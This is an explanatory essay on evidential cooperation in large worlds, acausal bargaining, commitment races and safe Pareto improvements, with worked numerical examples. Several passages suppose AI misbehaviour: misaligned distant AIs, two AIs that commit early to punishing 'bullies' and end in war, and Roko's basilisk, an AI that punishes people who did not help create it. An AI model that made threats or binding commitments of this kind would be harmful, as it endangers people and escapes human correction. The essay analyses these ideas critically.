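In a large world, each agent must also consider the many others who share its values and may give when it gives. Let *n*₁ and *n*₂ be the numbers of agents on each side, and *c*₁₁ and *c*₂₂ the correlations within each side. The first side gains if *n*₂ × *c*₁₂ × *g*₁ exceeds *n*₁ × *c*₁₁ × *l*₁, and the condition for the second side is the mirror image. Multiplying the two conditions together removes the numbers of agents:

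(*c*₁₂ × *c*₂₁) / (*c*₁₁ × *c*₂₂) × (*g*₁ × *g*₂) / (*l*₁ × *l*₂) > 1

Finnveden applies this to a paperclip maximiser that can make a paperclip for $6 or a staple for $1, and a staple maximiser elsewhere that must pay $6 for either. The paperclip maximiser can make six staples for each paperclip it gives up. If there are only two agents and the correlation between them is 0.1, they can't make a deal, because 0.1 × 0.1 × 6 is 0.06, which is less than 1. But if there are huge numbers of both kinds, and the correlation is 0.2 within each kind and still 0.1 between them, the result is (0.1 / 0.2)² × 6, or 1.5, and a deal is possible. With equal numbers of each kind, each staple maximiser would have to make between two and three paperclips for every paperclip that each paperclip maximiser gives up.

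If there were ten times as many staple maximisers, each would have to make only a tenth as many paperclips. Having more agents on one side therefore changes the terms of a deal but not whether one is possible. The same is true when the correlation is stronger on one side than the other. If the paperclip maximisers thought their influence on the other side was only 0.05, and the staple maximisers thought theirs was 0.2, a deal would still be possible, but the number of paperclips required would rise to between four and six.

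This requires both sides to know all these numbers and to know that the other side knows them. If they disagree about how many agents are on each side, there may be no terms that both accept. Such disagreement could easily arise, since agents may take their own existence as evidence that their kind is common.

Finnveden expects the first fraction in the formula to be less than 1, because agents usually have more influence on those who resemble them. If the correlation between the sides were a tenth of the correlation within each side, the fraction would be 1/100. The benefits the two sides could give each other, multiplied together, would then have to be more than a hundred times the product of what they gave up.

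### Distant civilisations and distant AIs

Finnveden, in *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, tried to put a number on how much more people should care about strangers' values because of ECL. Let *f* be the average overlap between our values and those of a random distant civilisation. Without ECL, a benefit to that civilisation's values is worth *f* times as much to us as the same benefit to our own. Let *r* be how strongly our choices correlate with those of civilisations that don't share our values, relative to those that do. If the others face a similar choice to ours, ECL multiplies the value of helping a random civilisation by

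1 + *r* × (1 − *f*) / *f*

Finnveden guessed that *f* is about 18 percent and *r* about a third, which gives a multiplier of about 2.5. A benefit to a random civilisation's values would then be worth about 45 percent as much as a benefit to our own, instead of 18 percent. He called his numbers "terrible" and settled on a range of 1.5 to 10 for the multiplier. People who already care a great deal about strangers' values would add little weight, because their *f* is close to 1.

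These figures cover only civilisations whose values come from evolved species. Misaligned AIs, whose values differ greatly from what their makers intended, may control many others. Finnveden thinks including them would change little. He doesn't expect misaligned AIs to control many more civilisations than evolved values do, and he thinks there is a weaker case that their choices correlate with ours. Adding a group of similar size with a weaker case for correlation could at most double the value of helping distant civilisations.

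AIs may not be better partners than evolved aliens, even if most AIs follow EDT and most evolved creatures don't. A person who follows EDT might have more influence on the average AI than on the average alien, but the AIs would have little influence on evolved creatures, since few of those would reason as the AIs do. In Finnveden's formula, the AIs' lack of influence would tend to cancel out the person's advantage.

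People also have few ways of giving distant AIs what they want. In *Implications of ECL*, Finnveden suggests building AI so that, if it turns out misaligned, it still has some desirable inclinations and values. But it is hard to tell which changes would do more good than harm. He doesn't think cooperation with distant AIs makes it much less valuable to align our own. Distant AIs might have far more to offer us than we have to offer them, but they have a reason to offer it only if they think their choices are tied to those of creatures like us. Finnveden still thinks such cooperation might be important, but he isn't confident that it works.

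### What would have happened otherwise

To know what it gains from a deal, an agent must know what would happen without one. In ordinary bargaining, that is whatever happens if talks break down. Distant agents hold no talks, so it isn't clear what to compare a deal with. Treutlein mostly assumes that without cooperation, each agent would serve its own values. This assumption becomes a problem when two agents can cooperate at a third's expense.

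Finnveden illustrates this with a game for three players, here called Ida, Jon and Kay. If Ida presses her button, she and Kay each lose $1 and Jon gains $3. If Jon presses his, he and Kay each lose $1 and Ida gains $3. If Kay presses hers, she loses $1 and Ida and Jon each gain $1. The players can also give one another money.

If nobody presses, everyone has $0. If only Ida and Jon press, they gain $2 each and Kay loses $2. If all three press, Ida and Jon gain $3 each and Kay loses $3, for a total of $3. Kay would refuse any deal that left her below $0, because she would do better if nobody cooperated. But if Ida and Jon paid her enough to reach $0, they would keep at most $1.50 each on average, which is less than the $2 each they can get without her.

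Kay might do better to accept that the other two will cooperate whatever she does. She could then press her button, hoping each will pay her 75 cents. Ida and Jon would have $2.25 each, and Kay would have lost only $1.50. But Finnveden doesn't know how to turn this reasoning into a general procedure, or whether Kay would be right to expect the money.

Treutlein calls an outcome stable if no group could get more for all its members by leaving the deal. He proves that stable outcomes always exist when each agent's utility is the sum of every agent's contributions to it, provided that any group that leaves must expect the others to choose the efficient arrangement that is worst for the group. He also suggests a different default, which is the best an agent could do for itself if the others chose the efficient arrangement that is worst for it.

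This doesn't solve the problem in Finnveden's game. The default would be $0 for Ida and Jon and a loss of $2 for Kay. The Nash solution would give each player the same gain over that default, about $1.67, so Ida and Jon would still prefer the $2 they could get by leaving Kay out.

The choice of default can also reward agents for threatening harm, and much of the later work on acausal bargaining is meant to prevent this.

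### Rules of thumb

People can't calculate all this. Gloor (2018) had already argued in *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* (MSR stands for multiverse-wide superrationality) that they shouldn't consult an exact compromise for every decision. He recommended "cooperation heuristics", which are simple rules that come reasonably close to the compromise. For example, people could help other cooperators' values when this does a lot of good and requires little sacrifice, and avoid harming those values for small gains. Gloor notes that this is sensible even for people who reject ECL. However, following such rules misses most of the possible gains.

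Agents differ in how common their values are, how well others understand them and how easy those values are to serve, so the same heuristic can lead to different acts. Some agents might work on projects that several value systems support, while others, if unusually well placed, might help a value system that few can serve. Gloor considers the second kind of help riskier because it may do nothing for the agent's own values, or even harm them, and so depends more on others doing the same.

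He worried most about agents who follow a different rule from the one they believe they follow, which he called "superrationalizing". The Straightforwardists, for example, might want much the same things as most cooperators. They might then decide that a rough guess at what most cooperators want is good enough, and assume that everyone else will be equally casual. But a rough guess works for them only because popular projects already suit them. The Complicatedists, whose values are rare and hard to serve, have no such reason to be casual. They may instead take special care to protect rare values, and wrongly expect the Straightforwardists to do the same.

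For a similar reason, Gloor distrusts claims that a particular project is "good for" ECL. If everyone chose a popular project because it raised the total, people with rare values could end up with less than if nobody had cooperated. People following a heuristic should therefore try to notice when they are the right person to help a neglected value system. This is good advice, but it requires some of the calculation that heuristics are meant to avoid.

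### Values that leave room for gains

Alice and Bob gain from cooperating because Bob's goals have diminishing returns. If two agents value resources linearly, so that the billionth unit is worth as much as the first, and share no goals, they have much less to gain. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) notes that even if two such agents could fill both their galaxies with something almost ideal by both their standards, each would only double what it had. To gain a hundredfold, they would need something nearly ideal for a hundred value systems at once.

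The gains can be much larger if agents also share a goal that each of them values only a little. In Forethought's example, a million people each own a galaxy, which they can fill with either simulations of themselves or happy, flourishing people. Each person values simulations of herself a thousand times as much as the happy people, but doesn't care about simulations of anyone else. Without coordination, everyone makes simulations of themselves. If they all switch to making happy people, each gets a million galaxies that are each worth a thousandth as much to her as a galaxy of her own simulations, so the outcome is a thousand times better for her.

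People on Earth would need taxes or contracts to bring this about, because each would like the others to switch while she carries on as before. ECL removes that temptation, because switching is worth it for her if each of the others is more than 0.1 percentage points likelier to switch when she does.

That figure assumes nobody else wants simulations of her. In a large enough universe, she has exact copies who do, and their choices are much more closely tied to hers. Forethought's multiplier is therefore the number of correlated agents who share her widely held goal, divided by the number who share her private one. Its authors disagree about its size because they disagree about how closely an agent's way of deciding is linked to its private goals. If DiGiovanni is right that agents correlate mostly with those who share their values, the multiplier could be quite small.

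The result also depends on linear values. Some people's spending today looks as if they set aside a fixed share of their resources for each kind of good, whatever it costs. If agents in distant galaxies are like this, cooperation would reduce the resources needed to achieve the shared goal, but no one would devote more to it. Even if they did, the outcome would be only as good as the goal, which might be worthless, such as nothingness, or bad, such as sadism.

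## Threats and the race to commit first (from 2019)

Agents that would all gain from a deal can still disagree about its terms. If they can predict one another, the agent least willing to give way tends to get the best terms, so each has a reason to make itself stubborn early. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argued that this incentive could lead even clever agents into disaster.

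A commitment race is a contest in which each agent gains by binding itself before it learns what the others have done. Kokotajlo considered agents that judge every choice by its expected consequences and don't care how the situation arose. He calls them bullies because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless they have a reputation to protect. Among such agents, whoever commits first largely controls what the others do.

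### Chicken with a predictor

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each can swerve or dare the other to. In the version that Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) use in *Open-minded updatelessness*, a crash loses each driver 10, and a driver who swerves while the other dares loses 1. Suppose that if both swerve, each loses 0.5:

| | Bob swerves | Bob dares |
| --- | --- | --- |
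| Alice swerves | −0.5, −0.5 | −1, 0 |
| Alice dares | 0, −1 | −10, −10 |

If Alice thinks Bob will dare with probability *r*, daring is worth −10*r* to her and swerving is worth −0.5 − 0.5*r*. She should dare only if *r* is below 1/19, or about 5 percent. But if she throws her steering wheel out of the window and Bob sees it, he loses 10 if he dares and 1 if he swerves, so he swerves and she loses nothing. Bob can do the same to her if he acts first. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

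An agent can commit first without committing earlier in time. Macé and colleagues replace Bob with a predictor who moves before Alice and knows exactly how she will respond. If she would swerve on seeing him dare, he dares, and she loses 1. If her policy is to dare whatever he does, he foresees this and swerves. Alice gets her way in the second case, even though the predictor moves first and knows more, because only he adapts to the other's policy. An agent that wants others to adapt to it should therefore settle its policy before it learns theirs.

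Agents that follow UDT settle their whole policy in this way, so Kokotajlo thinks others have a strong incentive to become updateless as soon as they can. They would still have to decide how long to think about game theory before committing. The pressure to commit early may be greater between distant agents, because each works out what the others will really do and nobody can bluff.

Kokotajlo describes two AIs that think about game theory for a little while and then bind themselves to punish bullies heavily. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, and the other defines it as demanding more than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Many years later they meet and fight an all-out war, although each had only meant to protect itself.

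Kokotajlo argues that the race pushes even such capable agents to commit before they have thought enough to see the danger. He also responds to the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. He says that an AI could bind itself just by changing its code, while few people can make a lifelong commitment at will, and that people do fight when nobody keeps order. He does not claim that disaster is the likely outcome.

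Given the numbers above, agents also have some reason for caution. If two drivers who haven't bound themselves would both swerve, binding oneself without looking is worthwhile only if the chance that the other driver has already done so is below 5 percent. A worse crash lowers that limit. The race is therefore most dangerous for agents that underestimate how many others are racing.

### Threats without contact

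A threat can work in the same way between agents that never communicate. Miriam, who cares about hungry people everywhere, might work out that a distant ruler will starve his own subjects unless people like her do him a favour. Suppose the favour is worth 5 to the ruler and −5 to Miriam, while the famine is worth −1 to him and −20 to her. If she gives in with probability *g*, his threat is worth 5*g* − (1 − *g*), or 6*g* − 1, so he gains by it if *g* is more than 1/6. The universe-wide values that make acausal trade possible also make an agent easier to threaten. This ruler has nothing to threaten Tom with, because Tom cares only about Earth.

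Miriam can protect herself by being someone who never gives in, as FDT recommends in cases of blackmail. If the ruler knows this, he has no reason to threaten her.

This fails if the ruler committed himself before he worked out what Miriam would do, perhaps expecting her to give in. Let *s* be the share of possible threateners who will carry out their threats regardless, and suppose the rest threaten only people who would give in. For each possible threatener, refusing loses Miriam 20*s* on average and giving in loses her 5, so refusing is the better policy only if *s* is below 1/4. Macé and colleagues find a similar limit in Chicken. Suppose a predictor has probability *p* of being "crazy", meaning that he dares whatever Alice's policy is. Always daring is then worth −10*p* to her. Swerving when he dares is worth −1, because a normal predictor will then dare too. Always daring is therefore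 better for Alice only if *p* is below 1/10.

Miriam also needs to distinguish threats from harsh offers. A ruler who would end a famine in return for a favour is offering a trade, while one who would start a famine if refused is making a threat. The difference depends on what the ruler would have done if nobody could respond, which a distant agent may find hard to work out. Bostrom and others later suggested that norms among distant civilisations might restrain threats.

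The best-known argument of this kind is Roko's basilisk, which the LessWrong user Roko proposed in 2010. He argued that a powerful future AI might punish people who foresaw it but didn't help create it, because the prospect of punishment would give them a reason to help. According to the wiki article *Roko's basilisk*, most commenters rejected this because once the AI existed, punishing people for past decisions would only waste resources. Some decision theories allow agents to carry out acausal threats, but that doesn't mean agents who follow those theories would give in to such threats. The threat would also need far more shared information and trust than people have with an AI that doesn't exist yet. In 2014, a *Slate* article described LessWrong users as "freaked out" by the idea. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* objects that the article never established how many of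 them, if any, believed it.

### Commitments open to later insight

Agents might avoid getting stuck with incompatible demands by making commitments they can revoke. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between AI systems, discusses this in its research agenda of April 2026. Suppose two AIs can each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of some resource, but neither can quickly check what the other has done. Both may then commit before they discover the conflict. Each could instead promise to back down if the other's demand was incompatible. But an opponent who knew this could safely demand more, so each might decide not to make the promise.

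*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that an agent should not simulate the other agent until it has made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The remaining, weaker claim was that if both sides race and their demands overlap slightly, the proposal could keep the overlap from causing a disaster.

Macé and colleagues consider agents that commit to a policy before they have thought of some possibility. Suppose Alice hasn't thought of crazy predictors when she commits to always daring, and then she sees the predictor dare. An "open-minded" agent asks what it should have believed at the outset had it thought of this possibility, and follows the policy that would have been best given those beliefs. If Alice decides she should have considered crazy and normal predictors equally likely, continuing to dare has an expected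 value of −5 and swerving −1, so she swerves.

A normal predictor can exploit this by daring to make her think of crazy predictors. She then loses 1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have lost nothing against him. Macé and colleagues show that no policy can always avoid such exploitation and also be the best by the agent's improved beliefs. They prefer to accept some exploitation, which seems sensible when the alternative is to ignore a likely crash. But accepting it doesn't end the race, because opponents still gain by doing strange things that change what Alice takes seriously.

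Agents may also fail to agree because they have private information. A strong party might want to prove its strength to make its opponent back down, but the proof could show the opponent how to defeat it. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) model agents that can commit to reveal private information only on certain conditions, such as what the other agent has committed to do. They prove that, under some assumptions, such agents can reach efficient agreements without a mediator. The method relies on computer programs that are transparent to one another, so it is of little use to civilisations that can only guess at each other's plans.

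### Safe Pareto improvements

If agents can't be stopped from making incompatible demands, they might still make the resulting conflict less harmful. A Pareto improvement is a change that benefits somebody and harms nobody. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) looked for changes that are certain to leave all parties at least as well off, however they would otherwise have bargained.

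In their main example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert, and whether to raise an army. A country with an army gets 5 if the other has none, while the other loses 5, so both commissions raise armies. The possible results are as follows, with Aliceland's utility first:

| | Both have armies | Neither has an army |
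| --- | --- | --- |
| Both demand the desert | −3, −3 (war) | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The countries could try to agree on who gets the desert. But if each expects the other's commission to back down, each expects to get 2, and no agreement can give both of them that much.

Instead, each parliament can instruct its commission to raise no army, on condition that the other parliament does the same. It also tells the commission to treat a clash of demands as worth −3, for instance by paying the commissioners accordingly. The commissions now face the same strategic problem as before, so they should make the same demands. If they would have gone to war, both countries now get 1 instead of −3, and otherwise the outcome is unchanged.

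The parliaments don't need to know how likely war was. If the commissions would have played the game's only symmetric equilibrium, with each demanding the desert a quarter of the time, the chance of war was 1 in 16, and each country's expected utility rises from 0.75 to 1.

The argument assumes that the commissions ignore options that are worse for them whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption would fail if the commissioners noticed that a clash was now harmless and became bolder. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) makes the same assumptions for commitments that the parties can check only afterwards.

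Surrogate goals apply this idea to threats. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed them in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann first wrote about them publicly in 2017. Miriam might build a successor that hates a harmless pile of blue bricks slightly more than it hates a famine. If the successor is as likely to give in to a threat to build the pile as to a threat of famine, and building the pile costs the ruler no more than causing a famine, he may as well threaten to build it, and nobody starves if he carries out the threat.

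### Who would agree to them

Such an arrangement makes everyone better off than before, but an agent might still refuse it for fear of losing bargaining power. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé studied this in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), using programs that read each other's code. In one example, two assistants arrange a meeting for their employers. The first slot is worth 3 to one employer and 1 to the other, the second is the reverse, and a third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants insist on different slots, there is no meeting and both employers get 0. This can happen even though the programs can read each other, if each employer is confident that the other's program will yield.

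The proposed solution is a program that bargains as it otherwise would but, if the demands conflict, accepts a fallback when the other program specifies the same one. In this game the natural fallback is the third slot. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that every player will be willing to use some program of this kind if all are sure that nobody will punish a willingness to renegotiate. Under similar assumptions, players are also willing to guarantee one another at least the lowest payoff each could get from any efficient outcome. That payoff is 1 in this game, so conflict leaves nobody worse off than giving in completely would have.

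The fallback can encourage stubbornness. An assistant who would have accepted the first slot to avoid getting 0 can now insist on the second without risk. His employer gets 1 either way, but the other employer gets 1 instead of 3. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, agents will therefore take part only if doing so doesn't lead the others to demand more. It isn't clear how to define this condition. An agent might demand 60 percent whether or not its opponent takes part, even though it would have demanded only 50 percent if it had known from the start that the opponent would refuse.

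Agents might also insist on different fallbacks, which would bring back the original bargaining problem. The existing results assume that agents commit independently and can check exactly how others would have responded to different commitments. Surrogate goals, a remedy for hasty commitments, may work only if an agent adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments.

In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) found that safe improvements exist in more games if players can also destroy some of their own gains or pay one another. If players can also make contracts with outsiders, an improvement exists in nearly every game where one player's gain isn't always another's loss. Civilisations beyond each other's horizons can't pay one another or sign contracts. They could still destroy some of their own gains or adopt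 surrogate goals, but others would have to infer from a distance that they had done so.

### Deals that depend on uncertainty

Commitment races make it seem wise to delay binding decisions until everyone knows more. But Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some mutually beneficial deals disappear if the parties wait. For example, nobody can insure a house against a lightning strike that has already happened.

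In the paper's main example, the United States and China expect advanced AI to give one of them control of 10,000 units of resources and leave the other with 1. Both value every tenfold increase in resources equally. If a country has probability *p* of winning, the gamble is worth as much to it as a guaranteed 10⁴ᵖ units. At even odds this is only 100 units for each country, so 9,800 of the 10,000 units are left over as the joint gain from a deal. The gain shrinks as one side becomes more likely to win:

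| Chance that the stronger side wins | Joint gain from a deal |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 9,800 |
| 90% | 6,016 |
| 95% | 3,688 |
| 99% | 879 |

At 99 percent, a deal is still possible, but the stronger country would demand at least 91 percent of the resources.

Learning more reduces the average gain from a deal, even if the odds are already uneven. If one country has an 80 percent chance of winning, a deal gains about 8,400 units. Suppose new information is equally likely to change this chance to 70 or 90 percent. The gain would then be about 9,350 units at 70 percent or 6,000 at 90 percent, which averages less than 7,700. The stronger country may prefer to wait for better terms, but the weaker one can offer it a larger share to settle now.

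The paper also warns that people might sign away resources before they understand what they are worth. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for shares in national wealth, and most quickly sold theirs for very little, leaving a small group of insiders with much of the wealth. Forethought suggests limiting how much anyone can stake and letting a later arbiter cancel deals that were clearly unwise when people made them. Enforcement is also a problem, because a country about to win everything has a strong incentive to break its promise. An agent that follows UDT would keep such a promise, but others would need a way to know that it follows UDT.

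Early deals and commitment races both reward agents for deciding before they know more, but they depend on different kinds of ignorance. In the example, both countries gain by agreeing before they know which of them will be lucky. In a race, an agent gains at another's expense by committing before it knows what the other has decided. Two agents could therefore learn as much as possible about each other's values and ideas of fairness, while agreeing on terms before they learn whom those terms favour, as Oesterheld recommends for ECL. Distant agents may not be able to fully separate these two kinds of knowledge, since working out what a civilisation wants may also reveal how powerful it is.

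### Why similar agents have less reason to race

Cooperation based only on similarity, as in ECL, seems to avoid the race. Throwing out the steering wheel helps Alice because Bob responds to it, whereas in ECL nobody responds to anyone else's commitment. When Alice plays Chicken against an exact copy, both lose 10 if she dares and 0.5 if she swerves. Committing early doesn't help her, because her copy will commit just as early.

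This holds even if the other driver isn't an exact copy of her. If the other driver has a 30 percent chance of daring when she dares and a 10 percent chance when she swerves, daring is worth −3 to her and swerving is worth −0.55. Threats look worse for the same reason, because an agent's decision to threaten others is evidence that agents like it are making threats too, some of them against what it values. Choosing bargaining terms that suit oneself is likewise evidence that others are choosing terms that suit them.

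ECL agents can still have a reason to decide early. As in Oesterheld's game by post, finding out what the others will do can destroy the correlation that made cooperation worthwhile. Deciding before they find out preserves a benefit they all share.

Similarity offers less protection when agents are in very different positions. If a ruler can threaten others and knows that nobody can threaten him, his decision to make threats is no evidence that he will be threatened, and only a theory like UDT would give him a reason to hold back. Similarity also doesn't protect an agent from predictors who reason differently. Such a predictor could work out that Miriam gives in to threats and exploit this, however well she cooperates with agents like herself. And if two similar agents both follow CDT, each treats the other's choice as fixed, so both may throw out their steering wheels for the same reasons.

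## Are distant agents' choices really tied to ours? (2019 to 2025)

Cooperation based on similarity makes sense only if your choice is evidence of what distant agents choose and such evidence is a reason to act. Most decision theorists take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so they presumably reject the second condition. In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021) argued that altruists who lean towards this view should usually act on the evidence anyway, in case they are wrong. Some people who reject CDT have come to doubt that distant agents' choices are tied to ours closely enough to matter.

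### A bet on the less likely theory

The wager starts from a version of Newcomb's problem with lives at stake. One box always holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. The second holds ten doses if a predictor expected the player to take only that box, and is empty otherwise. The predictor is right 99 percent of the time. Under EDT, taking only the second box saves an expected 9.9 lives and taking both saves 1.1, a difference of 8.8 lives. Under CDT, taking both boxes always saves just one more life than taking only the second.

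Suppose the player weights the stakes under each theory by her credence in it, or how likely she thinks it is to be correct. If her credence in EDT is more than about 10 percent, she should already take one box. If it is only 1 percent, the stakes under EDT would have to be 11.25 times as large for her to do so. They can easily be that large if other people face similar problems and tend to decide as she does. If her taking one box raises the probability that each of *n* others does too by 1 percentage point, the stakes under EDT rise to 8.8 × (1 + 0.01*n*) lives, which is large enough when *n* is 1,025. The stakes under CDT don't change, because her choice has no effect on theirs.

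These people could live on Earth in the future, not only beyond our cosmological horizon. MacAskill and colleagues cite Bostrom's estimate that the Earth alone could sustain 10¹⁶ future lives of normal length, and some of those people will presumably reason much as she does. Even if her credence in EDT were one in a million, about 11 million such people would be enough. But their number matters only if she cares whether strangers are cured, because if she wanted only to save herself, having more people like her would not raise the stakes.

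The wager also assumes that people should hedge between decision theories. MacAskill and colleagues support this with two more versions of the problem, in which the uncertain box holds either $1 million or nothing. In the first, the other box is known to hold $980,000. Taking only the uncertain box and taking both are then each worth $990,000 under EDT, but taking both is worth $980,000 more under CDT. In the second, the other box is known to be empty, so the two options are worth the same under CDT, but taking only the uncertain box is worth $980,000 more under EDT. Someone unsure which theory is right should surely take both boxes in the first case and only the uncertain box in the second, but neither theory by itself supports both choices.

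It is harder to say what rule she follows when she hedges. If she is unsure which decision theory is right, she should presumably also be unsure how to weigh the theories, how to choose between methods of weighing them, and so on without end. One method is to follow the theory she thinks most likely, and anyone who accepts it can ignore the wager. MacAskill and colleagues consider this a major challenge and assume that somebody will find an answer.

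### Putting two theories on one scale

The claim that more is at stake under EDT requires a scale that applies to both theories. MacAskill and colleagues argue that such a scale is easier to find for EDT and CDT than for moral theories, because EDT and CDT disagree only about which probabilities to use. A life saved is worth the same to the player whichever theory is right.

This choice of scale might settle the result in advance. Suppose someone is unsure whether to maximise total or average welfare, and gives the two views equal stakes in a world with one person. In a world with a billion people, giving everyone a little more welfare will then matter a billion times more on the total view, so the average view will hardly ever count. Many philosophers would call this comparison unfair.

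MacAskill and colleagues reply that their scale can also favour CDT. In their example, a player can give $10,000 to charity for certain, and the uncertain box may hold another $20,000 for it. Her evil twin faces the same choice with half the money, always decides as she does, and gives to an organisation that undoes the charity's work dollar for dollar. Under CDT she has $10,000 at stake. Under EDT she would have $9,600 at stake without the twin, but his matching choice cancels half of that, leaving $4,800.

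A large universe might contain many evil twins, as well as agents who tend to do the opposite of what she does. If they exactly balanced the agents who help her aims, the extra stakes under EDT would disappear. MacAskill and colleagues answer that an exact balance would be a striking coincidence. If the harmful links were more common, EDT would recommend taking both boxes, and more would still be at stake under EDT than under CDT.

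That answer is weaker than it looks, because the player has to act on what she believes. If she has no idea which kind of link is more common, the two possibilities cancel out in her calculation even though the real numbers differ, so she needs some evidence. She does know of one agent who reasons as she does and shares her aims, namely herself, and evolution probably leads most creatures to prefer happiness to suffering. A slight imbalance is enough if there are many agents. If 51 percent of the linked agents share her aims and 49 percent want exactly the opposite, the number of agents she needs at a 1 percent credence rises from 1,025 to about 51,000.

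### When totals are infinite

In an infinite universe, the player may have infinitely many exact copies in the same situation. This seems to make the wager overwhelming, but the argument runs into the problem of infinite totals, which Oesterheld left unsolved. If infinitely many people save ten lives each, the total is no larger than if they save one each. Bostrom argues in *Infinite Ethics* that the world probably contains infinitely many good and bad things, and that we should reject any ethical theory that can't handle this.

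One proposed remedy is to compare acts within larger and larger regions centred on the agent. An act is better if it has the higher expected value in every region beyond a certain size. In a region with a thousand copies of the player, 9,000 more lives are saved if they all take one box and find ten doses than if they all take both and find one. With a million copies, the difference is nine million. Under CDT, the difference is one life in a region of any size. So for any credence in EDT above zero, EDT prevails once the region is large enough, and the exact scale for comparing the theories no longer matters.

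This remedy makes the value of an act depend on where people are. Suppose that in every large region, two agents make the same choice as the player for each one who makes the opposite choice. Both groups are infinite, so the same people could be rearranged so that every large region contains two agents who make the opposite choice for each one who makes the same choice. Under the rule, the player should now take both boxes, although every person is exactly as well off as before. The rule therefore conflicts with the Pareto principle, under which one world is at least as good as another if the same people exist in both and everyone is at least as well off in the first.

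Keeping the Pareto principle also creates a problem, because Amanda Askell showed in 2018 that, together with some other plausible assumptions, it implies that there are many pairs of infinite worlds that nobody can rank. MacAskill and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to people who want to avoid this result. They think these people will probably accept a view that supports the wager.

Knutzen argues in *Every History* that if the universe is infinite, then on realistic assumptions every history the laws of nature allow happens somewhere, and nothing anyone does changes the moral quality of the world as a whole. He concludes that principles on which people should promote value must have a limited scope. If they covered only the region an agent can affect, Miriam would have no more reason than Tom to care about a famine in another galaxy, and ECL would lose one of its premises.

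Nguyen and Aldred discuss these problems in *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* (2024), their list of objections and replies. They think most of the leading proposals for dealing with infinite totals leave ECL intact, but they say Bostrom's "causal approach" would cause particular trouble for it. Another proposal gives each person a weight that depends on how long a computer program must be to pick that person out. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI and philanthropy, thinks this proposal may be the best available, although he calls it arbitrary because the weights depend on the programming language.

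They also consider whether the wager is a case of Pascal's mugging. They think the objection succeeds against people who are almost certain of CDT and cooperate only because so much would be at stake if CDT were wrong, but they don't think anyone should be that certain. About a fifth of the decision theorists surveyed in 2020 took one box, so a one-in-a-million credence that CDT is wrong seems hard to justify.

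### Predictions that nobody can check

People who accept EDT still have to judge how strong the correlations are, and there may be no right answer. Judging a correlation means comparing two predictions about the other agent, one for each choice you might make. You will make only one of these choices, so at most one prediction can be tested, and neither can be if the other agent is beyond your horizon.

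Some writers on acausal trade conclude that correlations between agents' choices are partly subjective. Suppose Alice's program in fact cooperates, and she asks what Bob's program would have done if hers had defected. This is like asking whether Fermat's Last Theorem would still hold if some digit of pi were different. If a mathematician wrongly believes a conjecture, somebody may eventually disprove it, but two reasoners might agree about everything anyone can check and still answer questions like Alice's differently. FDT faces the same difficulty with logical counterfactuals, but here it also affects EDT.

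The disagreement can change what agents do. In the earlier example of the spare planets, giving is worthwhile if the correlation exceeds about 8.3 percentage points. Suppose one civilisation estimates it at 10 points and gives its planet away, while the other estimates it at 5 and keeps its own. Neither will ever observe anything that could show which estimate was better.

Even agents that can read each other's code might fail in this way. Suppose the code is too complicated for either to work out the other's final decision. Alice considers binding herself to a cooperative rule, but she predicts from rules of thumb that Bob would react badly, so she doesn't. Bob's own rules of thumb would have led him to cooperate in return. They miss a deal that would have benefited both, neither discovers a mistake, and the same thing can happen again. Talking may not solve the problem. If Alice's program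 prints "If you say coconut, I will cooperate", Bob still has to judge what the program would do if he said it.

Logical inductors, a formal model of reasoners that gradually learn mathematics, can stay stuck like this forever, even as their beliefs about actual mathematics become arbitrarily accurate. If they sometimes cooperated at random, they could discover the benefits they were missing. But choosing at random also means sometimes defecting, which could ruin cooperation that was already working.

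The problem may be milder in practice. Agents that disagree can test their rules of thumb on other questions whose answers they can check, and trust the rules that do best. Civilisations that have no contact can't compare results, but they may arrive at similar rules if a few rules predict well almost everywhere. The person who set out this objection in detail guessed that it had only a 20 percent chance of stopping superintelligences that tried to coordinate.

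Agents also don't have to agree about correlations to make a deal, as the asymmetric version of ECL shows. But Finnveden notes that anyone looking for such a deal must estimate how much influence the other parties think they have, which adds to the guesswork.

### Agents who decide alike may also want alike

Even if the correlations are objective, they might be with the wrong agents. DiGiovanni thinks agents may well correlate much more with those who share their values, and doubts that ECL should guide the actions of humans, early AIs or, probably, advanced superintelligences.

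In the earlier model of a million agents, your influence on agents with other values was half your influence on agents with your values, and sharing was the better choice. If the ratio were a tenth, sharing would bring your values only $6.57, while keeping the money would bring them $21. Sharing would then be worthwhile only if each dollar given up produced about $9.60 for the common pool instead of $3.

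Another critic, who accepts ECL in principle, has given a reason to expect this pattern. For two agents' choices to be linked, both must reject CDT, process information in similar ways, and have similar enough evidence to reach the same conclusion about whether they are linked. Unrelated agents seldom match that closely by chance. Two animals that look and behave exactly alike usually share an ancestor, and two minds that reason alike probably share an origin too. A common origin also tends to produce common values. The agents linked to a given person would then be an unrepresentative sample of all cooperators, and she could not infer what they want from what cooperators in general want.

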